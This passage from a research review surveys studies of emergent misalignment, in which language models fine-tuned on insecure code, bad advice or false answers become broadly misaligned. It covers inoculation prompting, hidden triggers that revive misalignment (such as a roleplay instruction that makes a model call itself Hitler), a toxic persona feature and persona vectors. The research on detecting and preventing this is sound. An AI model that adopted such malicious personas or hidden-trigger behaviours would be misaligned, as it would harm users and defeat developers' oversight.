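Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve characters. They propose that the instruction makes the unwanted output less surprising, so its log loss is already low and training changes the network's general behavior less. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. The more strongly an instruction brought out the behavior before training, the better it tended to work as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. In the base version of Qwen 2, however, the instructions worked even though none of them produced any cheating before training.

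The two explanations are related. If every hypothesis about the speaker predicts the output equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, and this is most likely when the output is unsurprising. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues connects surprise to a named character. They first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish and one called Alice answers in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with only "You are Bob" as the instruction. This was about as effective as a direct instruction at preventing the model from learning to speak Spanish by default. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

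Some results don't fit either explanation well. GPT-4.1 models that Tan and colleagues had inoculated with the "evil" instruction still wrote insecure code without it. If the instruction had fully explained the flaws, the Assistant should have gone back to writing secure code. The models seem to have learned the narrow habit separately from the broad character. Small changes in wording can also matter. When Wichers and colleagues tested flattery, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was, and it is hard to see how these two instructions imply different speakers.

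#### Prompts that bring the behavior back

Inoculation can hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching control with GPT-4.1 and confirmed that the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they put the same questions into a message about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

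A small imbalance in the evidence could produce something like this. In the worked example, malicious programmers wrote a requested flaw 95% of the time and the others 90% of the time. One example would barely change the probability of malice, but 100 would raise it from 2% to 82%. To prevent any inference about character, the requests would have to explain the flaws almost perfectly across thousands of examples.

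Other triggers are harder to describe as inferences about a speaker. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary data and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. When they asked the model for its name in the format of those 90 answers, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave the name Hitler in at most 1% of answers when that instruction was absent at test time, and in close to 100% when it was present. But the models also gave the name Hitler in many answers when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". No sensible reader would infer an unexpected character from an order not to adopt one, so these models seem to have responded to the form of the instruction rather than its meaning.

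This matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models, as Dubiński and colleagues note. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers that it had generated itself, only the exact training instruction triggered misalignment, in 11.6% of answers. The rate was 21.6% when the false answers came from another model. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed training prompt can make wanted traits, as well as unwanted ones, depend on the prompt.

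### From tax policy to criminal justice

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether data that would pass a content filter can have effects as broad as those of harmful data such as insecure code. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had each answered from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were in dry academic prose and kept strictly to economics. A typical right-leaning answer argued for low taxes on capital because high ones discourage investment.

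Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning answers moved its answers to the right on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and fine-tuning it on the left-leaning answers moved them to the left. Even its stated preferences in food and vacations shifted. Its answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The pattern also appeared in multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without a judge. In Gemma 3, a smaller open model, the shifts went in the same directions but were less than half as large for the right-leaning data and about half as large for the left-leaning data.

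Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalization and suggest that the model infers an identity from the answers. People's opinions on tax and policing tend to go together, so a network trained on human writing should infer one from the other. But some of the shifts suggest word association instead. Right-trained models tended to choose a right turn at a fork, clockwise stirring, and starboard over port, although supporters of low taxes have no known preference for starboard. Left-trained models tended to choose left and counterclockwise.

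#### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

If fine-tuning only conditioned the network on evidence about the speaker, putting the same examples in a prompt should have a similar effect. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples and told it they were its own earlier answers. On new questions about economics, this reproduced most of the shift. On other topics, the examples usually pushed the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but not nearly as far.

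The comparison isn't quite fair, since the fine-tuned model saw 200 examples four times each. The contrast is sharper for emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues could not reproduce it by putting examples in the prompt, and neither could Graham and colleagues with five examples of insecure code, even though the earlier numbers would give a 98% probability that the speaker is malicious after five flawed replies.

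Examples in a prompt and examples in training may change a post-trained network in partly different ways. That seems more likely than the explanation a defender of conditioning could give, which is that post-training has given malice a prior far below 2%. Each flawed reply favors malice over care by 90 to 1, so five of them would multiply the odds by about 6 billion, and the prior odds of malice would have to be below about 1 in 6 billion for the prompt to fail.

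#### Right-leaning training and left-wing extremism

Graham and colleagues also wrote two sets of 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme views, one right-wing and one left-wing. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme). They had a second version of each economics dataset, with the same content rewritten in the friendly tone of ChatGPT:

| Fine-tuning data | Right-wing test | Left-wing test |
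|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Right-leaning, friendly tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Balanced, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning, academic tone | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning, friendly tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The second row fits poorly with the idea that the model had inferred a right-wing identity. Training on right-leaning answers nearly tripled the model's score on the left-wing test, leaving it slightly more extreme on that test than on the right-wing one. Training on balanced answers also raised both scores.

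The friendly versions suggest that the academic tone, not the economics, probably caused most of the extremism on the opposite side. The right-leaning friendly version raised the right-wing score about as much as its academic counterpart did, but barely raised the left-wing score. The left-leaning one had about two thirds of its counterpart's effect on the left-wing score and did not raise the right-wing score. Many of the prompts asked the model to argue for an extreme position, which a detached academic might do for either side. This detached academic could also be called a persona, but then the model inferred at least two things from the data, a political leaning and an academic manner.

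The political result was clearer when prompts simply asked the model what it thought of a group of people. After right-leaning training in the academic tone, 28% of the answers were extreme, compared with 0% after balanced training and 1% after left-leaning training.

### Doubts about the persona selection model

Critics say the persona selection model has mostly explained results already known, and that surprising predictions made in advance would be better evidence. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested the reverse of emergent misalignment. A model trained to be helpful without regard to safety was fine-tuned to behave well in only two areas, harassment and illegal activity, and it also behaved better in areas that had been removed from the training data. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) objects that the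 persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be or whether that persona will explain all of the model's behavior. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* compares Anthropic's list of possible views of Claude to free association. Others doubt that fine-tuning selects a malicious persona. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that GPT-4o merely loses its inhibitions, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether the network becomes worse at keeping personas apart.

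Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. On one extreme view, the network is only a simulation engine, and every goal that a chat model pursues belongs to the Assistant. On the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant when that serves them. An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching between personas. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, this mechanism could learn to pick whichever persona held the user's attention, even if none of the personas had that aim. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could make chat models less like their base models, and so perhaps less like any persona. They had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year.

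## Persona features inside the model and rival explanations

Behavior alone can't show that a fine-tuned network has changed its estimate of who is speaking, because training might have broad effects without any such inference. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, contrasts two accounts of emergent misalignment:

- On the inference account, the network already has a general representation of the kind of person who is writing. Bad advice is evidence about that person, so training revises the representation. Behavior then changes on every subject because the network uses the same representation everywhere.
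- On the accumulation account, training adjusts whatever helps the network produce the bad advice. Some of these adjustments happen to affect other behavior too, so the breadth is a by-product.

Nadaf names three points on which the accounts differ:

| Question | Inference | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link between bad advice and broad misalignment exist before fine-tuning? | Yes | No |
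| Would removing one particular set of directions from the activations prevent broad misalignment? | Yes | No |
| What happens if the same amount of bad data covers more subjects? | More misalignment | No extra misalignment |

The contrast is less sharp than it appears in the table. A network could already have a direction for hostile language that doesn't represent any particular speaker. Training on bad advice might strengthen that direction, and removing the direction might prevent the training's broad effects. Evidence for the inference account therefore has to show that a direction represents a speaker and responds to what the training examples imply about that speaker.

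### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the features that change when GPT-4o becomes misaligned. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for pretraining text. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. From the 1,000 most promising features, they selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly when used for steering, with at least 90% of answers still coherent.

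The strongest of these features is called the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it responds most to speech by morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it responds to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

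Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. One responds to long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Training on obviously wrong answers activated some of the sarcasm features and led to more absurd or satirical replies, while training on subtly wrong answers activated a feature for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors.

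The inference account predicts something like this, since a reader might take a harmful answer for the work of a villain and an absurd one for a joke. The accumulation account didn't predict that the features would correspond to characters, but it can accommodate the result. Villains and jokers give a lot of the bad advice in human writing, so features associated with them would help a network produce it. Comparing models in this way finds only existing features that became stronger or weaker, as Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and would miss any new ones that fine-tuning had created.

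Two other results suggest that GPT-4o and related models already had a bad character they could adopt. Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it gives much less information about how to behave than a written example does. Some of the resulting models mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

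The teaching control would test more directly what the feature represents. Researchers could measure the feature's activity after training on insecure code that users had requested for a class. If the feature represents the speaker's character, its activity should rise much less than after training on the same code without that request. If it rises equally, the feature probably tracks the flawed code.

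### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", another kind of direction, which they find by starting from a description of a trait in ordinary language. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method takes the difference between a model's average activations for responses that express the trait and for those that don't, much as Karvonen did for chess skill. Researchers can then use the vector to steer the model, or monitor the model by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector.

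*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model shows the trait. Both accounts are consistent with this correlation. It shows that the vector is a good measure of the model's character, but not that the model inferred that character from the training examples.

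They also found that adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can stop the model from acquiring that trait. This resembles inoculation prompting. If the activations already point towards malice, malicious examples put less pressure on the network to move further in that direction.

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model away from a misalignment direction while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering in random directions caused no increase. According to Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensated for the steering. This could happen whether the direction represents a speaker or only a style of output, so these results don't favor either account.

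### The Assistant axis

The inference account requires networks to represent speakers before any fine-tuning on bad data. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such representations by having three chat models play 275 characters, including consultants and ghosts. The models answered 240 questions as each character, under five different instructions. The researchers averaged the activations for each character and looked for the main ways these averages differed.

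In all three models, the largest difference was between fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, and professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary Assistant was close to the professional extreme. The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the average activation of the Assistant minus the average over the other characters. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to write that they had lived a human life or to adopt another identity. For example, Qwen 3 32B, playing an economist, wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

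Lu and colleagues then used axes from two chat models to steer the corresponding base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose, and used words such as "friendly" and "helpful" more often. The axis was therefore already associated with kinds of people in the base models.

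The main differences between characters were also nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma. But the base model processed only answers that the chat model had written, so this doesn't show that a base model would produce the same range of characters by itself.

A model can move away from the Assistant without becoming malicious. An angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon was more likely to help with harmful requests. Drake and Eberstadt separated these two changes in Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning the chat model on secure code moved its activations back towards those of the base model about as much as fine-tuning on insecure code did. Only some of the models trained on insecure code also moved towards the misalignment direction, and only these gave misaligned answers. Emergent misalignment in these models is therefore more than a loss of the Assistant's training.

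These results support the inference account's assumption that a representation of the speaker exists in advance. They leave open whether the network revises it by treating training examples as evidence.

### Removing and adding a reckless speaker

Nadaf tried to separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the words. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first wrote a response under a neutral instruction. The model then read this response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical both times, any difference in the activations over its tokens reflected the description of the speaker.

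Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, and for each subject kept the four directions that best captured the difference. The four sets overlapped by 0.513 on a scale where random sets would score about 0.0008. About 82% of the directions they shared lay outside a similar set for writing style. Nadaf found these directions before fine-tuning the model on anything harmful, so they can't be a product of that training.

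To remove a set of directions u₁ to u_k from an activation *h*, Nadaf subtracted the part of *h* that lies along them:

h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · uᵢ) uᵢ

Here the directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Nadaf applied this at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice. In a separate experiment, Nadaf added the directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned on bad data:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
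|---|---|
| Fine-tuned normally on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the reckless-speaker directions removed | 0.0% |
| No harmful fine-tuning, directions added weakly | 0.3% |
| No harmful fine-tuning, directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Adding a random direction of the same size caused no misalignment. Removing the reckless-speaker directions from a model that was already misaligned reduced its misaligned answers by only 36%, so either the model had other ways to express what it had learned or the late removal was less effective. Nadaf also tried blocking weight updates along the directions while leaving the activations alone, but this made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the block.

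#### What the removal shows

The inference account predicted that removing the speaker's representation would prevent broad misalignment. But the removal also prevented the model from learning to give bad medical advice. Its score for following its narrow training fell from 0.902 to 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that hasn't learned the narrow behavior has nothing to generalize, so the accumulation account could also predict 0% broad misalignment. Nadaf notes that both measures are based on the same judge's alignment scores, so it's impossible to tell how much of the narrow skill was actually lost.

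None of Nadaf's interventions substantially reduced misalignment on other subjects while preserving the bad advice the network was trained to give. A method that did both would be much better evidence for the inference account, because the network would then have learned the narrow habit without changing its general representation of the speaker.

#### Intent and breadth

Nadaf also tested whether training responds to the intent behind identical code. For questions unrelated to code, he compared the log probabilities that the model gave to misaligned and aligned answers:

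M = mean log p(misaligned answer) − mean log p(aligned answer)

The first training step on insecure code tended to raise M more than the first step on the same code with an educational request, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. For its size, a step on ordinary helpful chat raised M even more than one on insecure code. After 375 steps, the models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the models trained on the educational version. The gap that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o was therefore absent, or even reversed. The inference account predicted a gap, and in this model only the small first-step difference supports that account.

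The test with more subjects also gave a mixed result. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. This raised the log probability of misaligned answers more than summing the weight changes from four separate fine-tunes did, as the inference account predicts. But on M, which also counts the aligned answers, the comparison went the other way. The four-subject model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, while single-subject models averaged 15.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. A model trained on harmless data from four subjects gave misaligned answers only 1.0% of the time, so variety alone did not cause the misalignment.

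A strong version of the inference account also predicts that a network's representation of the speaker can change with almost no harm to its predictions of ordinary text. This prediction failed outright, as Nadaf found that the loss rose unusually steeply along the weight directions that the misaligned models shared.

All these results come from one chat model. Nadaf did not repeat the extraction on the model's base version, so the reckless-speaker directions could come from pretraining on human text or from later training as an assistant. Finding them in the base model would connect them more directly to author inference. A larger model whose answers did show the teaching control's gap would also allow a fairer test of whether these directions cause that gap.

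### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

A network could fit the training data by learning to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that training produces broad misalignment instead because that solution is easier to reach. They compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). Drake and Eberstadt summarize the paper as concluding that broad misalignment has the lower loss.

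Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several schedules. No schedule produced a model that had learned the advice equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. On the largest sets of questions, the biggest such difference was about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

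Both accounts can explain why the broad solution is easier. On the inference account, few people are reckless only about money or malicious only when writing Python. On the accumulation account, a change that affects many subjects may be the fastest way to lower the loss.

Drake and Eberstadt found that the outcome also depends on how much of the network training can change. They compared full fine-tuning, which can adjust every parameter, with low-rank adaptation, which learns a small addition to the network's weights. The rank limits how complex this addition can be. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code each time:

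| Training method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Low-rank, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Low-rank, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Low-rank, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Low-rank, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

Low-rank training moved the model towards the misalignment direction, and full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update is too small to encode a specialized way of writing insecure code, so training uses an existing persona instead, while full fine-tuning can teach the model the narrow skill directly.

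The inference account alone doesn't predict this, because the examples give the same evidence about the speaker whatever the training method. It would need a further assumption about when training changes the persona rather than teaching a new habit. Capacity doesn't fully explain the result either, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed little misalignment from insecure code at any rank.

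Researchers could test whether ease of learning depends on the authors by pretraining two small networks. One would train on text in which the same writers give bad advice on every subject, and the other on text in which each writer is unreliable on only one subject. Both texts would contain the same bad advice in the same amounts. The inference account predicts that fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject would have broad effects mainly in the first network. Joshi and colleagues' experiment with equations by truthful authors had a similar design, and its result matched the inference account's prediction, but it concerned true and false arithmetic, not malice.

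### Villains in web text

If fine-tuning strengthens personas learned in pretraining, the text the model learned them from might also activate them. Vetter and colleagues tested this in four open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusals and the Assistant's identity. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Random features almost never had such an effect.

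Because the models' training data is not public, the researchers then searched a million web pages for text that activated the most effective features. They found fan-site text about villains, stories of domination, and sarcastic or angry opinion posts.

Fine-tuning on this human-written text did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even after the researchers cleaned it up and paired each document with a suitable question. At most 4.6% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, and the model with that rate also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When Gemma 3 was instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned and under 10% were incoherent. With new questions and answers based on random documents, 4.0% were misaligned, so the villainous content mattered in addition to any effect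 of the format or the AI's phrasing.

This result complicates the idea that personas return whenever a network reads about them. It is easier to reconcile with the inference account once we distinguish an author from a character. A fan who describes a villain is not a villain, so the fan's page gives little evidence about whether the Assistant is malicious. A harmful reply to a user's question gives much more. The accumulation account has a simpler explanation, that the generated examples looked more like the test questions.

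Zhang and colleagues found support for this second explanation. They compared how fine-tuning changed a model's activations for the training questions and for unrelated test questions. The changes pointed in similar directions, and the similarity was greater for test questions whose representations had overlapped more with those of the training questions before fine-tuning. This pattern could arise even if the model did not represent a speaker.

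They also fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. Both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated caused more. Human text can therefore produce the effect, contrary to what Vetter and colleagues' results might suggest. The inference account predicts that bad answers would cause more misalignment than good ones, but not that good answers would cause any. Wang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after a few steps of training on harmless human-written data. Some of the effect may occur because fine-tuning weakens habits the model learned in post-training.

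Vetter and colleagues suggest using human-written questions and answers to separate the effect of the format from that of AI phrasing. Researchers could also have the Assistant describe a villain's plan as a critic in one set of answers and recommend the same plan as its own in another. If the inference account is right, the second set should cause far more misalignment. If the accumulation account is right, the two sets should have similar effects, as long as the questions and wording are closely matched.

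### When personas become less distinct

If the inference account is right, a model whose inferences about the Assistant's character have changed should still be able to play other characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente tested this by giving four models 100 characters to play, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. As each character, each model answered 30 questions about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5.

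After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme answers more often. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The average spread of repeated answers by the same character also grew, roughly fourfold after insecure code and two and a half times after secure code. The models showed no detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple task that required the same form of answer.

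Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the models, Qwen3-235B, while it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They measured how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupied:

number of directions = (Σ λᵢ)² ÷ Σ λᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the amount of variation along one direction. If ten directions have equal variation and the rest have none, the formula gives ten. At the final layer, this number fell by 10.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after fine-tuning on secure code. If fine-tuning had shifted every character equally towards villainy, the number would have stayed the same.

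The misaligned models' own moral answers also differed from a villain's. After training on insecure code, most of the models rated nearly all moral concerns high when they weren't playing a role, whereas the original models rated care and fairness low when told to play toxic characters.

The accumulation account fits these side effects better, since it gives no reason to expect the network to stay able to represent other people. But much of the inconsistency also appeared after training on secure code, so inconsistency alone can't explain misalignment. Costa and Vicente point out that a network could both shift the Assistant towards a darker character and become worse at distinguishing characters.

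One proposed experiment is to fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers when it plays a range of other characters. If the Assistant still became broadly misaligned, the misalignment would not require damage to the other personas. If the misalignment disappeared, that damage might be part of the cause, though the extra training could also have protected the Assistant directly.

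### Training against a model's own beliefs

Someone who confidently gives a wrong answer is probably lying or joking if they know it is wrong, but is only mistaken if they believe it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a similar difference matters when fine-tuning a language model. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, Madrid was a mildly wrong answer and the Gulf of Mexico was a very wrong one.

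The less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became. When it was trained on math answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest. After training, the model wrote wrong answers to new math questions but still gave the correct answers a higher probability in multiple-choice tests. The researchers suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

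This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because they counted absurd and satirical replies as incoherent instead of misaligned. The subject may also matter, since a small error in a math problem looks like an honest slip, while subtly harmful health advice can look deliberate.

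In a more realistic test, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model one false version of a recent event at a time. They generated the training answers using two different instructions. The first told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The second described a world in which the false outcome was true, along with its consequences. They removed both instructions before fine-tuning. For 11 of 12 facts, answers generated with the second instruction caused less misalignment. Among the models trained on answers from the first, misalignment was higher when a probe found more remaining belief in the truth, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions.

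The inference account explains this well if the two sets of answers suggest different speakers, a liar and a person with a mistaken view of the world. But the researchers used eight persona vectors to compare the sets and found similar levels of dishonesty and manipulativeness. If the implied speakers differed, the vectors should have shown it, unless the difference involved traits they don't measure. The accumulation account didn't predict that belief would matter, but it could explain the result if conflicting answers require larger changes to the network.

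Because the model's disbelief is both evidence of dishonesty and a source of internal conflict, researchers would need to change one without the other to separate the two explanations. They could train on the same wrong answers with an added instruction that the user is playing a game in which every answer must be false. The answers would still contradict the model's beliefs but would no longer suggest a dishonest speaker. The inference account predicts little misalignment in this case, while the internal-conflict account predicts that misalignment will persist if the conflict does.
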